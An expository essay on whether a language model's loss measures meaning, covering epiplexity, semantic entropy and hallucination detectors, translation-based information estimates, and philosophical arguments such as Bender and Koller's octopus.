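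Nobody has to retrain anything to get the second model, because relabelling the inputs and outputs of the first is enough. Developers carry out a replacement of this kind anyway. A language model receives its tokens as index numbers, and it makes no difference to the attainable loss whether "rain" is number 312 or number 40,007. The loss depends on the pattern in which symbols recur. It doesn't depend on which symbols they are, or on what anyone uses them to refer to. (The replacement does have to be one-for-one. If "begins" and "starts" shared a symbol, the recoded text would be easier to predict.)

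The second demonstration keeps English as it is and changes the model. Consider the sentence "The doors open at seven and the film ___ at eight", with three candidates for the missing word:

| Next word | Share of writers who use it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| begins | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| starts | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| ends | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Suppose the next word in the text is "begins". Model A put most of its remaining probability on "starts", which means nearly the same thing, and model B put most of its on "ends", which means the opposite. Both have a surprisal of 0.86 bits because they gave "begins" the same probability, and the formula uses only the probability of the word that occurred. The training step that follows doesn't favor near-synonyms either. In the usual setup, it raises the score of "begins" and lowers the score of every other word in proportion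 to the probability the model gave that word. For model A, it lowers the score of "starts" eight times as much as the score of "ends".

### How meaning gets back in

Over many texts, A and B no longer have the same average surprisal. Model A's probabilities match how often writers choose each word, so its average surprisal at this position is the entropy of their choice, about 1.22 bits. Model B averages about 2.27 bits, because writers choose "starts" 40% of the time and B gives it a probability of only 0.05. The extra 1.05 bits are B's divergence from the source.

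Nobody supplied the information that "starts" is a near-synonym of "begins", but writers use it in that position because it expresses what they mean. They seldom write "ends" because a film whose audience arrives at seven is unlikely to be over by eight. What people mean therefore shapes the distribution, and a model reaches the lowest loss by matching that distribution. The cipher argument has the same limitation. The cipher hides what the symbols stand for, but it preserves every pattern that the writers' meanings produced, including the connections between the symbols for "doors", "seven" and "film". The demonstrations show that the formula makes no reference to meaning, but they don't settle whether a model that reaches a low loss has learned meaning. A later section discusses that question.

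A model matches the patterns in what people wrote, whether or not what they wrote is true. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that if the early steps of a piece of reasoning in the training data carry information about the answer that follows, a model with a small enough divergence from the data must reproduce some of that dependence. The answer here is whichever one the text gives, right or wrong. They also prove that a model can become more certain of its answer without the correct answer becoming more probable. They tested sixteen models on four sets of reasoning problems. In models trained only to predict text, growing certainty was not a reliable sign of progress toward the correct answer. The connection was generally stronger in models with further training on instructions or reasoning.

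### Why random letters have the most bits

The sentence "The bridge is closed until Monday" has 33 characters. At Shannon's rough figure of one bit per letter, encoding it takes about 33 bits. Encoding 33 characters drawn at random from the 26 letters and the space takes 157 bits, and no model of any size can do better on average. The random string takes almost five times as many bits as the sentence, yet a reader learns nothing from it, so bits do not measure content.

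A count of bits measures how hard a text is to predict. A text can be hard to predict because it has a lot of new content or because it has a lot of junk, and text from the internet has plenty of both. Finzi and colleagues mention configuration files with randomly generated keys, which raise the loss although there is almost nothing in them to learn. A low count doesn't indicate content either, since a page filled with the letter *a* takes almost no bits to encode and a reader learns nothing from it.

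### Separating structure from noise

To tell the two apart, Finzi and colleagues define a quantity called *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. They start from the full accounting mentioned above, which charges for the model as well as the data. A program P assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and its length in bits is |P|. Encoding the data X with those probabilities takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one with the smallest expected total:

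P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

Time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Entropy corresponds to an ordinary loss, summed over the dataset. Epiplexity, which the loss leaves out, is the amount of structure the program had to contain to get the loss that low. For random letters, the best program is a short one that assigns every letter the same probability, so epiplexity is tiny and entropy is large. For a repeating string such as 010101, both are tiny. Epiplexity is high only if the data contain many regularities, each of which saves more bits than it takes to store.

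The time limit makes the measure depend on the observer. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with limited time, almost the entire length of the string counts as noise and almost none of it as structure. Strong encryption, unlike the simple cipher, would similarly raise a model's loss on a text to that of random data, even though anyone with the key could still read the same message.

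A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to plot the loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. The area is large if the loss falls slowly over a long period, and small if it never falls or if it drops at once and stays flat. The scaling laws above give a formula for this area. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues list and unlimited computing power, the formula gives a trillion tokens of language roughly 90 billion bits of structure and 2.7 trillion bits of noise. A trillion tokens of small images have more noise, about 3.3 trillion bits, but only about 5 billion bits of structure. In a smaller experiment with a stricter estimation method, text again had the most structure, followed by records of chess games and then images. Over 99% of the information in the images was noise. These results fit the fact that models trained on text have proved useful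 for a much wider range of tasks than models trained on images.

### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues argue that epiplexity resolves three conflicts between classical information theory and what happens in practice.

By Shannon's measure, a fixed procedure can't output more information than it receives. But AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from rules that fit in a few hundred bytes and developed superhuman skill, stored in tens of millions of parameters.

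The order of the data doesn't change its total entropy, since the entropy of X plus that of Y given X equals the entropy of Y plus that of X given Y. But language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left. Similarly, it is easy to predict the product of two large primes from the primes, but very hard to predict the primes from their product.

A model can at best match the process that produced its data, but it may still need to contain more than that process does. For example, a mystery writer can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards. To predict the culprit's name, a model has to reason from the clues back to the culprit, which the writer never had to do.

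The classical statements are correct for an observer with unlimited time, who could work out all of chess from the rules. An observer with limited time can't, so the result of a long computation may contain regularities that this observer could not find before.

### An experiment with three rules

The clearest demonstration uses elementary cellular automata. An automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at every step. A rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row. They estimated the structure and noise in 100 million tokens of final rows.

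| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Noise | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Soon reaches its final level | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Makes no progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Keeps falling with more computing power | Medium | High |

The starting row completely determines the final one, so by Shannon's measure the final row adds zero bits under every rule. The three programs are also almost identical and take equally long to run. Yet only one of them produced material that a model could keep learning from.

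Developers who run short of text often have a program rewrite existing text and then train on the result. The rewritten text can teach something new to a learner with limited time, although the classical theorem suggests that it can't. Finzi and colleagues advise choosing transformations that no short, fast program can undo. If a short, fast program can undo the transformation, the total of structure and noise can rise by no more than the program's length, provided the learner has the extra time to run it. For example, undoing the one-for-one cipher takes a table of about 90 kilobytes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. That is negligible next to a trillion tokens of text, so training on enciphered copies would add practically nothing.

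But a transformation can be hard to undo without producing anything worth learning. Researchers believe that rule 30 is very hard to run backwards, yet it produced only noise. The experiment also used rows of cells instead of prose, so developers can't use it to determine which ways of rewriting a text will help.

### Structure without meaning

Rule 54 is a reason not to equate learnable structure with meaning. Its rows contain moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a model can learn a lot about these patterns, but the rows don't mean anything.

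Two texts with the same content can also differ in epiplexity because of how they are arranged. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. When the position comes first, a model has to work out which moves could have led to it. Both the loss and the epiplexity were higher in that version. The extra structure that models learned from it was partly useful. After some further training, these models were better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

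Conversely, equal amounts of structure can differ in what they are useful for. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures structure "irrespective of its content" and may have no bearing on a given task. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, prove a version of this for a simplified formula that approximates epiplexity. They construct two representations of the same inputs that get identical scores, although one allows perfect sorting into categories and the other allows only guessing. In their image experiments, the method whose representations were easiest to predict correctly identified what 3.3% of the images showed, compared with 7.0% for a method whose representations were much harder to predict.

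The division into structure and noise also doesn't depend on which information a reader needs. A model can learn from other texts how notices about bridges are usually worded, and that "until" often comes before a day of the week, but not that this bridge will reopen on Monday rather than Tuesday. Drivers need to know the day, but it counts as noise, along with the random letters.

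## Can the bits in a sentence be split between its meaning and its wording?

The writer of the bridge notice had to decide what to say, such as "Monday" rather than "Tuesday", and how to say it, such as "closed until Monday" rather than "reopens Monday". A model's loss on the notice includes bits for both decisions. Separating them would give us a measure of meaning in the same units as the loss. The algebra is short, but someone has to decide which texts have the same meaning.

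### The identity

Suppose people answer the question "When does the film start?" in five ways. Three of the answers mean eight in the evening and have a total probability of 0.80. The other two mean nine and have a total of 0.20. If each text x has exactly one meaning m, then the probability of the text is the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording among all the texts with the same meaning:

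p(x) = p(m) × p(x | m)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ p(x) = −log₂ p(m) − log₂ p(x | m)

| Answer | Probability | Surprisal, in bits | For the meaning | For the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At eight | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 8 pm | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| Eight o'clock | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.32 | 3.00 |
| At nine | 0.15 | 2.74 | 2.32 | 0.42 |
| 9 pm | 0.05 | 4.32 | 2.32 | 2.00 |

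Suppose people are asked when a film starts. The answer "Eight o'clock" has a surprisal of 3.32 bits. Only 0.32 bits come from the meaning, because most people say eight, and the other 3 come from the wording, because only one in eight of those people phrase it that way. "At nine" has a lower total, 2.74 bits, but 2.32 of them come from the meaning. By total surprisal, "Eight o'clock" is the more informative answer, yet someone who expected the film to start at eight learns more from "At nine".

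Averaging over all five answers gives the same split for entropy:

H(X) = H(M) + H(X | M)

H(M) is the entropy of the meanings, and H(X | M) is the average uncertainty about the wording once the meaning is known. In the example, the 2.01 bits are the sum of 0.72 bits for the meaning and 1.29 bits for the wording. This is Shannon's requirement that splitting a choice into two steps leave its total entropy unchanged. Here the steps are choosing a time and then choosing words for it.

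We can also split each token's surprisal, but the share for meaning can be negative. "At" begins both "At eight" and "At nine", so its total probability is 0.55 and its surprisal is 0.86 bits. Half of the people who mean eight begin with "At", so in "At eight" the wording accounts for 1 bit of that token. That leaves −0.14 bits for the meaning, which is negative because "At" lowers the probability of eight from 0.80 to 0.73. The next token, "eight", has a surprisal of 0.46 bits, all for the meaning. The two tokens together give 1 bit for wording and 0.32 bits for meaning, as in the table.

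### What training does to the meaning term

A model's expected loss splits in the same way. With r for the true probabilities and p for the model's,

−Σ r(x) log₂ p(x) = −Σ r(m) log₂ p(m) − Σ r(x) log₂ p(x | m)

Two models can have the same loss on the question about the film but make different errors. Model C gives both times the right probability but treats all the wordings of a given time as equally likely. Model D has the right proportions among the wordings but gives eight a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.80. Both have a loss of about 2.19 bits, 0.18 above the entropy, but model D answers "nine" 44% of the time, compared with 20% for model C and for people. The loss includes a term for meaning, but that term can't be recovered from the total alone.

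Training lowers the sum, so it can still improve the meaning term. Suppose that, on a set of questions, a model's top answer has a total probability of 70% across all its wordings but is right only 60% of the time. Taking a little probability from every wording of that answer would lower the loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that ordinary training should make such an easy improvement. They prove that a model's confidence in its top meanings matches its accuracy if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss.

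Whether training finds these adjustments is less certain. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only weaker versions of this claim, and they expect it to hold when a model can predict the meaning of its answer before producing the first token. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When models trained only to predict text answered in a word or a sentence, their confidence matched their accuracy well. The match was unreliable in models further trained on instructions and in models that reasoned step by step before answering. Models that reason first may be unable to predict their answers at the outset.

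### Sending only the meaning

Engineers who want to transmit messages in fewer bits have used the same split. Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, start from a *synonymous mapping*, which assigns to each meaning the set of messages that express it, with every message in exactly one set. In their example, six messages have probabilities of 0.3, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and an entropy of 2.471 bits. The two messages with probability 0.15 are synonyms, and so are the two with probability 0.1. Merging them leaves four meanings with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, whose entropy is 1.971 bits (Niu and Zhang call the unit a "sebit"). The half-bit difference is the wording term, because half the time the message comes from a pair of equally likely synonyms, and choosing between them takes one bit.

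Niu and Zhang call the entropy of the meanings *semantic entropy* and prove that it never exceeds the ordinary entropy, because the wording term in the identity can't be negative. They also prove a counterpart of Shannon's coding theorem: over long runs of messages, a code that preserves only the meaning can come as close as one likes to the semantic entropy. For the film times, the limit is 0.72 binary digits per answer instead of 2.01. The receiver always learns the right time, but may get "At eight" when the sender wrote "8 pm".

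### Semantic entropy as an error detector

Language models sometimes make up a different answer each time they are asked the same question. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. High entropy over answers might be a sign of such guessing, but it might also mean only that a correct answer can be phrased in many ways.

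Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed computing entropy over meanings. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 1.36 bits. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy stays the same, but semantic entropy drops to 0.47 bits.

In the 2024 version of the method, a program has the model answer the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second language model then compares the answers in pairs. If each implies the other, the program puts them in the same group. The comparison takes the question into account, because "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only when it answers a question about France's capital. The program then adds up the probabilities in each group, rescales the sums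 to total 1, and applies Shannon's formula. If the probabilities are unavailable, it uses each group's share of the answers instead. For example, if eight of the ten answers mean one thing and two mean another, the result is 0.72 bits.

The result only approximates H(M). Ten answers can miss rare meanings, and the program never samples the least likely tokens. Developers also usually divide the logarithm of each answer's probability by the answer's length so that long answers don't dominate, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that this step has little theoretical justification. The 2023 formula from Kuhn and colleagues also weighted every group equally, so it would have given 1.32 bits instead of 0.72 for the film times.

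Researchers usually test a detector by computing its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. With a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a given passage. When the model got a trivia question right, its ten answers had 1.9 different meanings on average, compared with 3.9 when it got one wrong. Farquhar and colleagues then tested 30 combinations of question sets and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. In those tests, the bits for wording were mostly noise that made wrong answers harder to detect.

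The method can't detect an error that a model makes consistently. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, they form one group and the entropy is zero.

### How newer detectors compare

This weakness matters more in recent tests. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared thirteen detectors on seven sets of questions and four models. Depending on the set, between 39% and 99% of the questions that a model got wrong had all their sampled answers in one group. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

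| Detector | Lowest AUROC in seven sets | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard semantic entropy | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Entropy from graded similarity | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| TopK, based on token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| CoCoA, based on token probabilities and similarity | 0.58 | 0.77 |

No detector was best in every comparison, and most differences between close competitors were within the margin of error. A classifier trained on labelled examples to combine both kinds of evidence was best in nearly half of the comparisons, though seldom for GPT-5.4.

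Part of the explanation may be that newer models have become consistent in their mistakes, but Pawar and colleagues also used a cruder test of sameness. They converted each answer to a list of numbers and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of checking whether the answers implied each other. Two financial summaries that differ in a single name or figure can easily be grouped together this way. The graded detector, which used the same similarities without a cut-off, scored 0.75 on the financial summaries, while standard semantic entropy scored 0.49, so the samples did contain differences that the grouping discarded. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, however, the graded detector did no better than chance on those summaries.

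The success of token probabilities suggests that removing the wording term can also remove evidence about the answer. TopK often assigned higher uncertainty to wrong answers even when all the samples had the same meaning. One possible reason is that ten samples are too few. A meaning with a 5% probability is absent from ten samples about 60% of the time, but the token probabilities can still reflect it. Another possible reason is that a model spreads probability over more wordings when it has little information about the subject.

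### Subtracting what a translation supplies

Grouping texts is impractical for most sentences, which have too many possible meanings to list. Translations offer a way around this. Suppose a French sentence S and an English sentence T have exactly one meaning, M, which they share, and that they have nothing else in common. Learning S then reveals M but nothing more about how the English will be worded, so H(T | S) = H(T | M). It follows that

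H(T) − H(T | S) = H(T) − H(T | M) = H(M)

The left side is the *mutual information* of the two sentences. Estimating it requires only a model that predicts English and one that predicts English from French, with no list of meanings.

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, measured this difference and called it *cross-mutual information*. They trained small models on proceedings of the European Parliament, using sentences available in all 21 languages studied. For English, the average sentence-level loss (a sentence's total surprisal, not divided by its length) was 154.2 bits. When the model also had the sentence in another language, the loss fell to 57.3 bits on average. A translation therefore supplied about 96.9 bits, or 63% of the total.

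This 63/37 split doesn't separate meaning from wording, because the figures vary with the other language and the direction of translation. For the same English sentences, Dutch versions supplied 86.5 bits and Romanian versions 106.1. Finnish supplied 92.1 bits of the English, while English supplied 98.0 bits of the Finnish. True mutual information is the same in both directions, but each of these figures comes from comparing two imperfect models. Bugliarello and colleagues therefore present their figures as a measure of how difficult translation is for a model.

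In practice, the split also has errors in both directions. Translations share names, numbers, punctuation and often the order of phrases with the original, so some of the bits they supply describe wording. Human translators also leave traces of the original language, which the experiment could not control for. But a model that translates badly doesn't extract the whole meaning, so part of the meaning term stays in the 57.3 bits. We can't tell from these figures which error is larger.

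Today's language models make the subtraction easier, because a user can put the source sentence before its translation. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) computed surprisals with and without the source for 420 language pairs. They were studying whether models treat political parties equally, and they report correlations with translation quality instead of the difference in bits. The difference could help interpret another of their results. On Portuguese parliamentary speeches of similar length, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had an average total surprisal of 521 bits for the Socialist Party and 592 for the far-right party Chega. The 71 additional bits might come from opinions that are rare in the training text or from unusual ways of expressing common ones, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

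The same subtraction works with clues other than translations. Philipp, Kölbl and Richter (2026), in *Semantic Information*, define the semantic information that a word or other sign carries about a document as how much knowing the sign reduces surprisal. They tested the idea on English fairy tales and German news. As with translations, the clue may help predict wording as well as content. A reader who knows a text begins "Once upon a time" can predict that a princess will appear and that the style will be old-fashioned.

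### The organization of a story

Zhong and colleagues' comparison of stories with random cutting also bears on the split between meaning and wording. The successive cuts of a text form a tree. Random trees had an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, while the stories had a surprisal of 2.56 nats per token. The figure for random trees comes from counting possible cuts. For example, there are 286 ways to place the three dividers that cut ten tokens into at most four pieces, so the first cut has an entropy of 8.2 bits. The calculation then adds the entropy of all the later cuts and divides by the length of the text.

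The best-fitting maximum number of pieces per cut was two for children's stories written by AI, three for those written by people, four for the fiction and six for modern poetry. With these maximums, the entropy of random trees was close to the measured surprisal for all four kinds of text. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the organization of meaning accounts for a major part of the unpredictability of text.

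The identity gives a reason to doubt that the part is as large as it appears from the numbers. If each text has exactly one tree, just as it has exactly one meaning, then the entropy of the text is the entropy of its tree plus the entropy of the words given the tree. If the trees took up 2.5 of the 2.56 nats, less than a tenth of a bit per token would be left for choosing the words. That seems too little, because the tree contains no words, and "The film starts at eight" and "The film starts at nine" would presumably have the same tree.

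Real trees must therefore be much more predictable than random ones, even if their pieces have similar sizes. Zhong and colleagues found a sign of this when the language model's cuts followed clause boundaries much more often than random cuts did. They also caution that their theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world, and that it doesn't fully divide the entropy among its sources.

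### Texts with two meanings

The identity assumes that each text has only one meaning. But "At eight" could also refer to a morning screening. Suppose it does so one time in ten, while the other answers stay unambiguous. There are now three meanings, and the text no longer determines which one the speaker has in mind. The identity needs a correction for the uncertainty about meaning that remains after reading the text:

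H(X) = H(M) + H(X | M) − H(M | X)

In the example, 2.01 = 0.95 + 1.25 − 0.19. The total is the same as before because the probabilities of the texts haven't changed.

When sentences are ambiguous, the meaning term can even exceed the total, because semantic entropy can then be larger than ordinary entropy. If everyone always says "At eight", but some mean the morning and others the evening, H(X) is zero and H(M) is positive. Niu and Zhang leave ambiguity for future work, arguing that it is secondary and that further exchanges between sender and receiver can remove it. That is reasonable for a conversation, but training on a fixed text allows no such exchanges. Kuhn and colleagues judge answers in the context of their question, which resolves some ambiguities but not this one, because the question about the film doesn't specify which screening the speaker means.

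### Chains of near-synonyms

Dividing texts into groups also requires sameness of meaning to be transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A must mean the same as C. Near-synonymy isn't transitive. A judge might accept "at eight" and "just before eight" as equivalent, and "just before eight" and "around quarter to eight", but not "at eight" and "around quarter to eight".

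Semantic entropy can depend on the order in which a program groups the answers. Suppose a model answers "just before eight", "at eight" and "around quarter to eight" equally often, and the program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If "just before eight" comes first, the other two join it, and the semantic entropy is zero. If "at eight" comes first, "around quarter to eight" forms its own group, and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

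Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, criticizes the method for this dependence on order and for trusting the judge. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their judge's decisions by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia and 95.5% on questions about passages. Liu treats each decision as a noisy observation, compares every pair of texts, and looks for the groups that best explain all the decisions. Under certain assumptions, Liu proves that the estimated entropy approaches the right value as the number of texts grows. But the proof assumes that true groups exist. Liu's method corrects for random mistakes by the judge, but it doesn't help if texts can be more or less similar in meaning, with no sharp line between same and different.

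*Kernel Language Entropy*, a method that *SeSE* (2025) describes, does without groups and computes an entropy directly from how similar the texts are. With two equally likely answers, the entropy is 1 bit if they have nothing in common and zero if they mean the same. If their similarity is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. The graded detector in the 2026 comparison uses the same kind of formula. This approach avoids the all-or-nothing decision, but without groups the identity has no M, and so no wording term to make up the rest of the loss.

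### Who decides what counts as the same

Niu and Zhang treat "She appeared happy and content" and "She appeared joyful and content" as carrying the same information, though a novelist might disagree, since joy is stronger than happiness. Sentences can also differ in emphasis. "The film starts at eight" and "It is at eight that the film starts" imply each other, but the second suggests that someone had the time wrong. Under two-way implication, as under the logical equivalence that Carnap and Bar-Hillel used, such differences count as wording.

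We could count tone as part of the meaning instead. If "Eight o'clock" is more formal than the other answers, it gets a group of its own. The split then changes, but the total doesn't:

| Answers count as the same if they | Meaning, in bits | Wording, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Give any time at all | 0 | 2.01 |
| Give the same time | 0.72 | 1.29 |
| Give the same time with the same formality | 1.16 | 0.85 |
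| Are identical | 2.01 | 0 |

All four rows satisfy the identity, so neither the identity nor the loss determines which grouping is right. Niu and Zhang base the grouping on the knowledge that sender and receiver share or on the system's requirements. Liu writes that users can define equivalence "arbitrarily" to suit their needs. Nakkiran and colleagues allow any grouping in their theory and note that a model's confidence may match its accuracy under one grouping but not under another.

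Researchers choose a rule that works for their task. For single sentences, Farquhar and colleagues required each to imply the other. For claims from biographies, they accepted implication in one direction as long as neither text contradicted the other. Pawar and colleagues set the similarity cut-off separately for each set of questions, at values from 0.80 to 0.95. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) applies semantic entropy in several languages with a cut-off of 0.75, which the researchers chose after native speakers had evaluated the results.

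These choices are legitimate, but they affect the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues report that a model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The judge put these answers in different groups because a year doesn't imply an exact date, so the program wrongly flagged the answer as a likely fabrication. The two answers mean the same thing for a trivia quiz, but not for a lawyer checking whether a contract had expired by that September.

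## Can training on wording alone still teach a model meaning?

A model's total loss stays the same however we group texts by meaning, so the loss does not measure meaning. But a model trained to lower the loss may still learn some meaning. Similarly, a machine that grades multiple-choice chemistry exams only compares pencil marks with an answer key, and it would give a perfect score to someone who had stolen the key. Yet students who prepare for the exam usually learn some chemistry, because the right answers depend on it.

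Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the moon to make the same point. Measurements of its movement are only positions and times, but gravity produced the movement, so a scientist can work back from the measurements to a theory of gravity. Text likewise contains clues to human concepts because people used those concepts to write it. The paper also cites AlphaFold, a program trained to predict the shapes of single proteins. It often arranges parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions.

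In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of reasoning that because developers train a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all the model does. The training objective shapes a system but doesn't fully describe the result.

None of this shows that language models do learn meaning, since a student can also get the right answers by stealing the answer key. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Part of the disagreement is over the word "meaning". Some writers use it for a link between words and things, others for relations among concepts, for what a speaker intends, or for what follows from a sentence. A model might learn one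 of these but not another.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that a model can't learn meaning from text alone in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey. An intent is always about something outside language, even if that is only a bank account or an imaginary world. They also recognize conventional meaning, which stays constant across an expression's uses and must also be checkable against the world. They argue that a system trained only on form receives no information about either kind of meaning.

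In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies need only be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and can't build anything, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this reply, but in Bender and Koller's view, all of its meaning comes from A. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

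The bear is the least convincing part of the story. Bender and Koller put the emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!", but today's chatbots give sensible advice. The request and the advice are both text, and a large collection of text contains far more about bears and sticks than two islanders' messages do. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that picks up general patterns doesn't have to memorize pairs. Millière and Buckner point out that language models produce text absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

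Bender and Koller's coconut example is harder to dismiss. If someone put a row of objects in front of the octopus and asked for the coconut, nothing it had learned from the cable would help. Bender and Koller add two similar cases. In one, a model trained on Java programs, without their inputs or outputs, has to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair, but say that this is their point, because the training data lack what the tests require.

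Their conclusion is narrower than people often assume, because it covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with pictures or with labels such as "entailed". They also grant that text-only models learn "some reflection of meaning", including which words are similar. So the disagreement is partly over whether this reflection is itself a kind of meaning.

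### Meaning as a place among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think that training on wording alone can teach a model meaning. They object that the octopus story relies on the assumption that reference, the link from a word to a thing, determines meaning. "Justice" is meaningful although there is nothing to point to, and so is "perpetual motion machine," although it can't refer to anything. "King of San Francisco" refers to nobody, yet we can reason that such a king would live in the Presidio.

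They argue that reference seems secondary even for concrete objects. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. People can recognize a new kind of stamp without having considered every possible kind, because they know that a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, called *conceptual role* theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its connections with payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

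Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. The octopus lacks that part of "coconut", but the word can still mean something to it, just as "water" meant something to people before they knew it was H₂O. It follows that one can tell what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or its loss.

They cite several experiments of this kind. A language model represents each word internally as a list of numbers, and the distances between the lists form a pattern. For colour words, the pattern in a text-only model resembled the arrangement of the colours themselves. Given a few examples that tied words to actual colours, models could match up the rest. In another experiment, a program lined up the patterns of two languages well enough to translate between them without a dictionary. Bender and Koller had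 already written that if this kind of translation became as accurate as ordinary machine translation, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

The colour result suggests that text can leave out fairly little. The model already had the arrangement and was missing a few links between words and colours. This partly answers Bender and Koller, though the model still needs those links.

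One problem with conceptual role theory is that if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, changing one connection changes every meaning, and no two people mean quite the same thing. Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, included connections from perception and to action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. They also think it is unclear whether statistical connections between words are the inferences the theory requires or only resemble them.

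### Borrowing reference from other people

A different reply accepts that meaning requires reference but denies that a speaker needs any contact with the thing referred to. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't mean anything. But suppose Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence to someone after reading it in a short and mistaken article. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

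Luke has never met Peano, can't tell Peano from Gödel, and has only one substantial belief about Peano, which is wrong. So his knowledge and experience can't explain why he refers to Peano when he uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, explain it by the word's history. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell a beech from an elm still refers to beeches when they say "beech", partly because ordinary speakers defer to people who know trees.

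If this is right, the training data are more than mere form. They consist of words that people have used to refer to things, and the words have that history whether or not a model has access to it. Whether a model's words refer then depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers who use "Peano" for Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think it looks more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument. They also leave open whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

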